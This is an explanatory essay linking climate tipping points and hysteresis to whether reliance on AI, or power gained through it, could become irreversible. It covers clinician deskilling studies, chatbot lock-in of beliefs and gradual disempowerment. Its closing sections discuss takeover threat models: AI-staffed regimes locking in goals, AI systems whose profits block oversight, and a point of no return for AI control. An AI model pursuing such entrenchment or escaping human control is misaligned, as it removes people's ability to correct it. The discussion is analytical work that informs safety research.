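Every tipping point needs self-reinforcing feedback, but most such feedback doesn't produce one. For example, bright ice reflects sunlight, so when some of it melts, the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat and more ice melts. Suppose that a first warming of D causes a further warming of rD, which causes r²D, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

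D + rD + r²D + … = D ÷ (1 − r)

Feedback can amplify a change without causing it to run away. RealClimate illustrates this with r, the size of each round of feedback relative to the one before. If r is 0.5, one degree of initial warming grows to two degrees in total and then stops. A change runs away only when r reaches 1, because each round is then at least as large as the last. The change continues until some damping effect becomes strong enough to stop it and the system settles into a new state.

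The simplest equation that behaves this way is:

dx/dt = x − x³ + μ

Here x is the state of the system and μ (mu) is the outside pressure, such as the temperature. For an ice sheet, x = −1 could stand for mostly frozen and x = +1 for mostly bare. The x term is the reinforcing feedback, which pushes the system further from zero. The −x³ term is the damping, which is weak near zero but outgrows the feedback as x gets larger in either direction.

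When μ is 0, x can stay still at −1, 0 or +1. The states at −1 and +1 are stable, because the system returns to them after a small push. At 0 it balances like a ball on top of a hill, and any push sends it towards −1 or +1.

Raising μ moves the lower stable state and the unstable middle state towards each other. They meet at x = −1/√3, when μ is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value the lower state no longer exists, so the system jumps to the upper one. The equation is symmetrical, so the upper state disappears when μ falls below about −0.385. Both stable states exist between these two values.

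The table follows a system through a full round trip, with enough time at each step for it to settle:

| Change in pressure | μ | State where the system settles (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1.00 |
| Raise | 0.3 | −0.79 |
| Raise | 0.5 | +1.19 |
| Lower | 0.3 | +1.13 |
| Lower | 0 | +1.00 |
| Lower | −0.3 | +0.79 |
| Lower | −0.5 | −1.19 |
| Raise | 0 | −1.00 |

Returning the pressure μ to 0 does not restore the old state, because the system stays near +1 until μ drops below −0.385. This is called hysteresis. Whether the change is permanent therefore depends on how far people can lower μ. They can undo the jump if they can push μ to −0.5, but not if they can only get it back to 0.

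Greenland's ice sheet, whose surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, seems to work like this. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for its collapse at about 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. But evidence from models and past climates suggests that ice would cover the whole island again only if warming fell below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. Between those temperatures, an existing ice sheet can survive, although a new one could not grow to full size.

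Models differ on the threshold. Three of the estimates that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed put it at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C, while a model that linked the ice to the atmosphere showed no threshold for complete collapse. Even in that model, some of the loss became irreversible once enough ice had melted to raise sea level by 3.5 metres.

### Level, speed and random shocks

In the round trip above, the system tips because the pressure gets too high. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from tipping caused by random shocks or by the speed of a change, and shows that a simple model of the planet's energy balance can tip in all three ways.

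A shock can push a system into its other state before the pressure reaches the threshold. In a climate system, the shock could be a severe drought or marine heatwave. In the two-state equation, it has to push x past the unstable middle state. When μ is 0, this takes a push of 1. When μ is 0.3, the system rests at −0.79 and the middle state is at −0.34, so a push of 0.45 is enough. Raising the pressure therefore makes the system more fragile long before it has to tip.

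Speed matters when a system can adjust to a slow change but not to a fast one. Soil microbes give off heat as they break down thawing permafrost. If the ground warms slowly, this heat can escape, but if it warms fast enough, the heat may build up and drive further thawing, an effect that researchers call the "compost bomb". (The two-state equation can't tip this way. If μ rises quickly to 0.3 and stops, x just takes a while to catch up.)

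Each kind of tipping calls for a different precaution. A cap on total warming would protect against tipping caused by the level of warming, but the warming could still happen too fast. The cap would also have to be well below the threshold to leave room for shocks.

Systems may show warning signs before they tip. In the two-state equation, small disturbances fade at a rate of 3x² − 1. The rate is 2 when μ is 0, about 0.9 when μ is 0.3, and zero at the threshold, so the system recovers more slowly as it gets closer. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report possible warning signals in western Greenland and the Atlantic circulation, and a loss of resilience across about 76% of the Amazon rainforest. These signals are consistent with an approaching threshold, but they do not show how far away it is. They are also little help in anticipating tipping caused by a sudden shock.

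### How much warming would it take?

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and models, and identified sixteen tipping elements. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025) has since revised some of their estimates.

| Part of the climate | Threshold, 2022 (range) | Time the change would take, 2022 (range) | Threshold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
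| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | About 1.5°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) | About 2.0°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 10 years | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) |

The ranges matter more than the central figures, because we may already have passed Greenland's threshold, or it may be more than a degree of warming away. The ice sheet would take at least about a thousand years to collapse, even with much more warming, so crossing the threshold would commit the world to sea level rise without anyone noticing a sudden change.

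The Atlantic circulation could change much faster, but its threshold is far less certain. The circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. Because the salt helps the water sink, the flow partly sustains itself. Extra rain and meltwater dilute the salt and weaken the flow, which then brings in less salt. A collapse would cool the region around the North Atlantic by 4 to 10°C.

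In the climate models that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed, the circulation collapsed in only five runs of two models, at 1.4 to 2.5°C of warming, and weakened gradually in the others. These results may understate the risk of collapse, because the IPCC judged that models tend to make the circulation unrealistically stable, and the models also leave out water from the rapid melting of Greenland. The central estimate fell from 4 to 2°C because of newer modelling, but Global Tipping Points still describes the likelihood of a collapse as uncertain.

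Warm-water reefs are the most urgent case. Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that these reefs are already crossing their threshold, now that the planet is about 1.4°C warmer than before the industrial era. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of them experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, in which corals lose the algae that feed them.

The announcement was partly a judgement about future warming. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, acknowledge that warming had already passed the central estimate of 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023. They waited because they were not yet sure it would soon pass the upper estimate of 1.5°C. They write that reefs can still function on a meaningful scale if temperatures settle below 1.2°C after as small and short an overshoot as possible.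 They also want less overfishing and pollution, to help corals survive the heat in the meantime.

### Why summer sea ice is different

Arctic summer sea ice was on the 2008 list, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues removed it, calling its decline a "threshold-free feedback". The ice has shrunk quickly since the 1970s, and losing it exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. This feedback isn't strong enough to make the loss self-sustaining, partly because the exposed ocean also loses more heat. The ice area has fallen roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, with no sign of a point beyond which the loss would continue by itself.

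The cited models still predict occasional ice-free Septembers in the Arctic above 1.5°C of warming, frequent ones above 2°C and one every year at about 3°C. But the ice would come back if the planet cooled. RealClimate estimated that even a complete loss of summer ice could reverse after a decade or so of cooling, perhaps a little longer if the layers of the Arctic Ocean had changed.

The Arctic's summer ice can disappear gradually, but its winter ice may behave differently. In some models it collapses abruptly, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues put its threshold at about 6.3°C of warming. Working out whether a loss is reversible requires studying the particular feedbacks, because neither the speed of the decline nor the amount of damage shows whether the loss can be undone.

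### Going past a threshold and coming back

Even a system with a real threshold and strong hysteresis can sometimes recover after passing the threshold, because the system takes time to change. Suppose μ in the two-state equation rises above 0.385 for a while and then returns to 0. While μ is above 0.385, x moves towards the upper state. If x is still below 0 when μ gets back to 0, it returns to −1, but if it has passed 0, it continues to +1. The point of no return therefore comes later than the threshold, and how much later depends on how fast people can reduce the pressure.

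*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, with the threshold set at 4°C of warming, to show that crossing a threshold can be reversible if temperatures fall quickly enough. In one simulation, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres a second and never recovered. In another, warming peaked higher, at 6°C, but came down to 1.5°C within 1,150 years. The flow weakened sharply and then recovered.

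The trade-off between how far and how long follows a simple rule, which Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived for pressures that rise and fall slowly along a smooth curve. A system avoids tipping if:

d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the furthest the pressure goes past the threshold, and t is the time it spends there. d describes how fast the system responds. It is the square of the rate at which small disturbances fade, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, in the limit as that distance approaches zero. For the two-state equation, d is 4√3, or about 6.9, so R × t² has to stay below about 2.3. An overshoot of 0.01 can last about 15 units of time, and one four times as large can last half as long, about 7.6.

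The rule holds only for small overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that for larger ones, the safe time shrinks faster than the rule predicts. Random shocks can also tip a system that never reaches its threshold. With such shocks, we can calculate only the probability of tipping, which rises with the size and length of the overshoot.

Systems that respond slowly to warming can tolerate much longer overshoots than fast ones. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues compared an ice cap, which responds slowly and has a threshold of 2°C, with the Amazon rainforest, which responds quickly and has a higher threshold. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle at 1.5°C, the ice cap melted but the forest survived, because warming never reached its threshold. When warming peaked at 5°C but settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived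 and the forest died back. Protecting both kinds of system therefore requires limiting how long an overshoot lasts as well as how high it peaks.

The details of these results are less certain than the principle. The models are very simple, the thresholds are assumptions, and the calculations treat each system separately. But the systems affect each other. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, weakens the Atlantic circulation, and Global Tipping Points finds that most such links make tipping more likely. The simulations also assume that the circulation takes centuries to collapse, which is doubtful. Armstrong McKay and colleagues give a central estimate of 50 years, and Hansen argued in 2026 that it could shut down within decades. With a threshold nearer 2°C and a faster collapse, a peak of 6°C would be far outside the safe range.

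An overshoot also has to end. Stopping emissions would not end it, because the temperature would stay near its peak for centuries. Only removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere or reflecting sunlight would lower the temperature in time.

In simulations by Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, the ice cap survived a peak of 3°C if warming returned to 1.5°C within 400 years. The practical point of no return comes much earlier than the physical one if nobody can remove carbon dioxide at close to the scale that Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues assumed in their experiment.

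Peter Cox, one of the scientists behind the 2021 study, told Mongabay (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021) that the results mean "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another scientist, Lade, worried that people could misread them as permission to wait a century before acting. The results don't support that reading, because every year of delay uses up some of the time available above the threshold.

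### Does the term help?

Some climate scientists would rather stop using "tipping point" as a general label. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025, first published online in December 2024), Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue that the term suggests a change that is abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but not abrupt on a human timescale. The decline of summer sea ice is neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, yet reviews often list it as a tipping point. People also apply the label to electric cars, migration and food waste, and Kopp and colleagues doubt that one framework can explain so many different things.

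Kopp and colleagues also question whether a single threshold always exists. In at least one climate model, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical emissions, so no fixed level of warming can mark the boundary. This is a good objection to publishing a single threshold temperature for the circulation, but it doesn't show that the circulation lacks a second stable state. Chance shocks can decide the outcome in a system with two stable states, and they accept that this model's behaviour is consistent with such a system.

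Kopp and colleagues' practical objection is that uncertain thresholds make poor targets. If scientists knew that disaster would begin at exactly 1.50°C, governments might reasonably go as far as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to stop warming at 1.49°C. But the published ranges span a degree or more, and the 2022 review found that the world might already have crossed five thresholds. Kopp and colleagues also argue that the review's title wrongly makes 1.5°C look like a physical boundary. Their criticism is largely fair, because although four of the review's central estimates are 1.5°C, the ranges for all four begin at or below 1°C.

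If people mistake the political target of 1.5°C for a physical threshold, they may despair once warming passes it, or stop trusting scientists if no obvious catastrophe follows. Kopp and colleagues also doubt that such abstract and uncertain dangers move people to act, although few studies have tested this directly.

Kopp and colleagues propose a test for using the idea in policy, which is whether someone can name an action that a government would take if it knew a tipping point was close, but not otherwise. For most proposed tipping points, they find only faster emission cuts, which are worth making anyway, and emergency attempts to cool the planet or shore up the ice. Coastal planners in some places already allow for rapid ice-sheet collapse, and didn't need a theory of tipping points to do so. Kopp and colleagues would describe each trait of a change separately and use the term "potential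 surprises" where nobody can estimate the odds.

Armstrong McKay concedes much of this in McKenzie's interview, which took place soon afterwards and covers similar objections. He agrees that people often portray thresholds as more definite than they are, which can encourage both fatalism and risky emergency measures. But he considers the idea "still useful" because it conveys that some changes lock in for generations, which a smooth curve of rising damage would not show. He also rejects the notion of one global tipping point after which all is lost. A 2018 paper speculated that 2°C of warming could trigger enough feedbacks to carry the planet to 4°C over about a thousand years, but he says there isn't evidence for this yet. If one system tips, people can still prevent others from tipping.

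Lenton and colleagues argue that governments should act despite the uncertainty, because if they wait to be sure that a system has tipped, they will be too late to prevent it. Kopp and colleagues also want urgent emissions cuts, because they argue that every fraction of a degree matters. The two groups therefore agree about most of what governments should do now.

Whether damage has thresholds matters more for policy once warming peaks. Global Tipping Points recommends bringing warming back below 1.5°C before 2100 and eventually below 1°C, because slow systems such as ice sheets can survive a brief overshoot but not a permanent one. A government that expected damage only to rise smoothly with warming would also see some benefit in cooling the planet, but would have no particular reason to hurry. If the ice sheets have thresholds, cooling could save them this century but come too late a few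 centuries from now. The possibility of thresholds passes Kopp and colleagues' test, at least in part, because it gives governments a reason to prepare for large-scale carbon removal before they know exactly where the thresholds are.

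## Can dependence on AI, or power gained through it, become impossible to reverse?

A claim that AI could push society past a threshold like an ice sheet's needs both a feedback that keeps the change going and evidence of hysteresis. Hysteresis means that the old state would not return even if people cut AI back to its earlier level. Most such claims include a feedback, but few include evidence of hysteresis.

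### Boundaries without numbers

In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) propose limits for AI, social media and other computing. They model these on the nine "planetary boundaries", environmental limits that scientists use to describe safe conditions for humanity, and judge that seven of those nine have already been crossed. Their own list has more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, ranging from shared facts to financial stability. They warn that crossing these boundaries may lead to "irreversible tipping points from which society cannot recover".

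None of the boundaries had a number when the report came out in March 2026. Its definitions and thresholds were still "under preparation", and a diagram that gives 1.5°C as the boundary for carbon has question marks for silicon. The report does include some measurements of harm, such as an estimated 26% increase in the risk of death from loneliness, about the same as from smoking 15 cigarettes a day. But that estimate doesn't show how much screen time it would take for loneliness to start sustaining itself.

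The definition is also looser than the warning, because Thomä and Caldecott place a boundary where a technology's contribution to social instability starts to outweigh its benefits. A technology can pass that point without any feedback, and people could then return to the other side of the boundary by using less of it.

In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä concedes that these thresholds, unlike those of the climate, "are not fixed". Stronger regulation and institutions move them further away, and weaker ones bring them closer. Thomä's example of a fixed physical threshold, 1.5°C, is poor because it is a political target. The concession is sensible, but it undercuts the report's comparison between a carbon budget and a limit on computing power, because a budget needs a fixed limit. The group's project page,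 *Silicon Boundaries*, addresses the more useful question of how much AI society can productively absorb and how to raise that amount.

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit had already criticised loose use of the term "social tipping point" in a 2022 review. Most of the research reviewed concerned changes that people wanted, such as a rapid shift to clean energy. Milkoreit found that researchers often applied the label too early, without defining the system or showing that it had all the features of a tipping point, and that they neglected existing theories of social change. An earlier definition by Milkoreit and colleagues requires a small change that triggers a much larger one, driven by the system's own feedbacks and ending in a different state that is often hard to leave. So far, the silicon boundaries don't meet that definition.

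### Do lost skills come back?

Loss of skill is easier to measure than loss of trust or democracy. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres before and after these tools arrived. In the three months before AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

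A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so a change in the season or the mix of patients could explain part of the difference. The doctors also kept using AI for other patients during the second period, so the study did not test whether their unaided skill returns once they stop using AI.

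A Norwegian trial did take the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After AI was gone |
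|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. That is plausible, but their trial can't confirm it, because neither group showed a clear loss to recover from. The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

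Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI was introduced, but caution that doctors may improve with practice over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that doctors who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

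None of these studies tested recovery from a demonstrated loss of skill. To do that, researchers would have to find doctors whose unaided detection rate had fallen, withdraw the AI and follow them for a year or so. A full recovery would show that the loss was a temporary harm, like the thinning of the ozone layer. If the doctors levelled off below their old rate, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

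A profession could lose a skill more permanently than an individual doctor could. In another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates stayed level after an initial 300 colonoscopies, which suggests a doctor could relearn the skill. But trainees need someone to teach them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could reduce the number of teachers. When people expect AI to take over a task, fewer learn it and companies invest less in training. The shortage of skilled people then makes the switch to AI more necessary. The paper doesn't estimate how strong this feedback is. Hospitals could weaken it by requiring doctors to do some of their work without AI.

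### Leaving one model is easier than leaving AI

In August 2025 OpenAI unintentionally tested how dependent users were on one of its models. When it launched GPT-5, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its warm style and described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, though that was still a lot of people because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

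OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o, but it took six months longer than planned and badly upset some users. The withdrawal was possible partly because OpenAI controlled the model. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its most devoted users could have kept it running themselves. Most users could also move to OpenAI's newer models. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how hard it is to leave one chatbot for another than of how hard it would be to give up chatbots altogether.

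Dependence can also persist because each user's choice affects everyone else's. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur modelled buyers choosing between two technologies, A and B, that both become more useful as more people adopt them. A buyer who would otherwise prefer A chooses B if:

r × (users of B − users of A) > a

Here r is the value that each extra user adds, and a is how much more the buyer likes A for its own sake. Suppose that a is 10 and r is 0.5. Once B leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer A choose B, so the lead keeps growing. When the lead reaches 100, winning back a buyer who prefers A takes a subsidy of 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40. The cost of reversal therefore rises with delay but remains finite.

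It can also fall sharply if people agree to switch together. American railways once used more than twenty different track widths. In 1886, railways in the South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track, most of it within two days, to match the rest of the country. A company that switched alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

The best-known example of such a trap is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists dispute whether it was ever a trap. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. A rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was supposedly faster. David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists paid for itself within about ten days.

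Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. In a 1956 government test, typists who stayed with QWERTY gained at least as much from extra practice as others did from switching. On this view, people kept QWERTY because the Dvorak layout wasn't enough of an improvement to justify switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the example, but not Arthur's model, which shows only that lock-in is possible. Their objection applies to AI too. A hospital that still uses an AI tool after ten years may be stuck with it, or may find it useful. To show lock-in, someone would have to identify an alternative that was worth the cost of switching and explain why the hospital still couldn't switch.

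### Could chatbots lock in false beliefs?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give an equation for a social threshold, which is rare in this debate. They worry that chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. People and chatbots would then count the same evidence over and over.

In their model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes independent measurements and also consults an AI, which combines everyone's opinions. The people don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own views. The group ends up confidently wrong if:

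(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by the left-hand side, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. When the left-hand side is above 1, early mistakes grow faster than evidence can correct them. In the researchers' simulations, groups converged on the truth when it was 0.9 and on a false answer every time when it was 1.1.

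How easily a large group crosses the threshold depends on how much weight the AI gives each member. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. But if the AI gave each person a weight of 0.01, so that together they counted as one person, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves before the group locked in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member usually falls as a group grows.

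The model also has a threshold without hysteresis. In its equations, if trust later falls below the threshold, old opinions lose weight each round and new measurements bring everyone back to the truth. The false belief is permanent only if people never become more sceptical of the AI. The model assumes that people always keep making independent measurements. In reality, they might stop, which would be much harder to undo.

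Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate a debate among 100 people. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that could see all their opinions. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On each topic, the group started with varied opinions and converged near one extreme. The result shows that language models can behave this way when researchers tell them to trust an authority, but real people have other sources of information and argue with each other.

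The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the researchers would expect if newer models were feeding recent opinions back to users.

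This supports the hypothesis only weakly. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. People may also send a chatbot less varied messages because they have settled on a few uses for it, not because they hold a fixed false belief. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. An experiment that later restored the original answers could also test for hysteresis.

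### What happens if institutions stop needing people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and workers have long received about 60% of national output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. If AI could do most of the work, those reasons would weaken. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them.

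Several feedbacks could keep this going. A company that replaces workers with AI can spend its profits on lobbying for looser rules that let it replace more workers. Remedies can also backfire. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A country that refused to automate might preserve its citizens' influence but lose ground to countries that automated.

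Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible", but their mechanism seems to work in both directions. A government that had to do without AI would need workers and soldiers again, and people should regain at least some of their influence. The loss would be permanent because the people who wanted to remove AI would no longer have the means to insist on it. Strikes don't work if nobody needs the strikers, and AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. This would be a point of no return for ordinary citizens, and it could exist without any hysteresis in the economy itself.

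Nobody can tell from Kulveit and colleagues' argument where the point of no return lies, and they list "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions that still need research. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Oil states might offer evidence on whether people can regain lost influence. If citizens soon gained more say whenever oil money ran out and governments had to tax them again, that would suggest they can.

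*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" catastrophes, in which a very powerful AI causes sudden disaster, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. One scenario is set in 2040, after years of deepfakes, mass surveillance and job losses. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

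Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs have no common unit, whereas carbon dioxide from every source adds to one measurable stock. Some of these harms also fade, as people find other work or learn to distrust videos. Kasirzadeh treats the values of the critical thresholds as outside the paper's scope.

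The scenario has more in common with tipping caused by a random shock. Slow recovery can warn that a climate system is nearing a threshold, and the accumulative view can be tested in a similar way. If AI is wearing down society's resilience, countries should take longer than before to recover from similar cyberattacks, power cuts or market crashes. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring that would pick up early warnings, though it would be hard to find enough comparable shocks.

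### People can see it coming

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include only feedbacks that make matters worse. People form opinions about a new technology, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to vary between the United States, Europe and China, which have very different laws and institutions.

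An important difference between social systems and the climate is that the people in a social system can foresee a threshold and change course before they reach it. Even a fairly accurate forecast of disaster may therefore fail to come true because people believed it and acted on it.

Expecting a disaster can also hasten it. Jedlička notes that customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, a company that expects its rivals to automate may automate sooner. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

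The historical evidence that people will resist is stronger than the evidence that they will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The reply from Kulveit and colleagues is that earlier governments and employers still needed people, and future ones might not. So the objection is strongest now, while workers can still strike and voters can still remove governments, and it is not a good reason to wait until the loss of influence is obvious.

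### Could a regime keep its goals for a million years?

Resistance would be least useful against a regime that could run and defend itself without human help. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider this extreme case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, an institution could use it to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that this is likely.

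The institution would first have to preserve its goals. With a written constitution, later generations have to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. An AI system that knew the founders' views in detail could answer such questions directly, and the institution could keep many copies of it. If a given piece of stored information had a 1% chance of being corrupted in each copy, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of copies were wrong would be about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

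Keeping the AI systems faithful to those goals would be harder, because they would have to keep learning, and what they learned might gradually change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest consulting a fresh copy of the original system before major decisions, and taking majority votes among systems with slightly different experiences. Voting removes random drift, but it doesn't help if new experience changes every copy in the same way. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such experiences by halting philosophical or even technological progress.

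Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues examine why past governments fell and how advanced AI might remove each cause:

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How advanced AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese policy | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace lost ones |
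| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power could keep control of new inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers joined coups or failed to stop them | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

The argument rests on demanding premises. Developers would have to learn how to give AI systems chosen goals reliably, which, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to do. One institution or alliance would need unchallenged military and economic power over the whole world, and its leaders would have to want their goals fixed. Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storing goals and defending a dominant institution, but less sure that they have found every way its goals could drift. They are most confident about periods of millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant society could last that long without solving many new problems.

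The argument that a regime could become permanent depends heavily on world dominance. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, which suggests that leaders who never died could keep a system fixed. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. If so, immortal leaders alone wouldn't make a regime permanent, because rivals and rebels would usually remove them.

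Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually do so. At 0.1% a year, the probability would reach 63% after a thousand years. But people who understand the danger could reduce the yearly chance. Some permanence might be welcome, such as an institution that protects basic rights indefinitely and leaves everything else open to democratic votes.

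A regime locked in this way would last because it noticed and corrected every departure from its goals, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. In a climate tipping point, by contrast, the change reinforces itself. The regime would not need hysteresis to last, but it would last only as long as its enforcement continued.

Outsiders can track how much governments still depend on human soldiers and police, even though they can't test whether a regime would last a million years. Past rulers have fallen when troops refused to fire on crowds or changed sides. As AI takes over more of the work of soldiers and police, fewer people will be in a position to refuse.

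## When is it too late to keep control of AI?

In October 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they lose most of their ability to do so, not the day an AI takes power. That loss could come years before the takeover, while governments and companies still appear to be in charge.

Kokotajlo was thinking about career choices. Someone who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years might reasonably spend six of them on a doctorate, but it would come too late to help if the takeover can only be prevented in the first five.

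The post gives three examples. In the first, a developer has built an AI far more capable than people and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to talk them out of it. In the second, many weaker AI systems already run parts of the economy and improve much faster than safety methods do. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but politics has become so tribal that no warning gets a fair hearing. Safety researchers may have fallen out with each other too.

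No AI has seized power in any of these examples, but some may be easier to reverse than others. Once rivals have released a dangerous AI, it may be impossible to undo the release, whereas a parliament could still restrict profitable AI systems if public opinion changed. Kokotajlo assumes, as a prediction about politics, that public opinion won't change in time.

Kokotajlo supports the argument by citing Toby Ord, who said that a delayed climate catastrophe should be dated to the last chance to prevent it. Ord was explaining to Wiblin and colleagues what he meant by a one-in-six chance that humanity loses its long-term potential this century.

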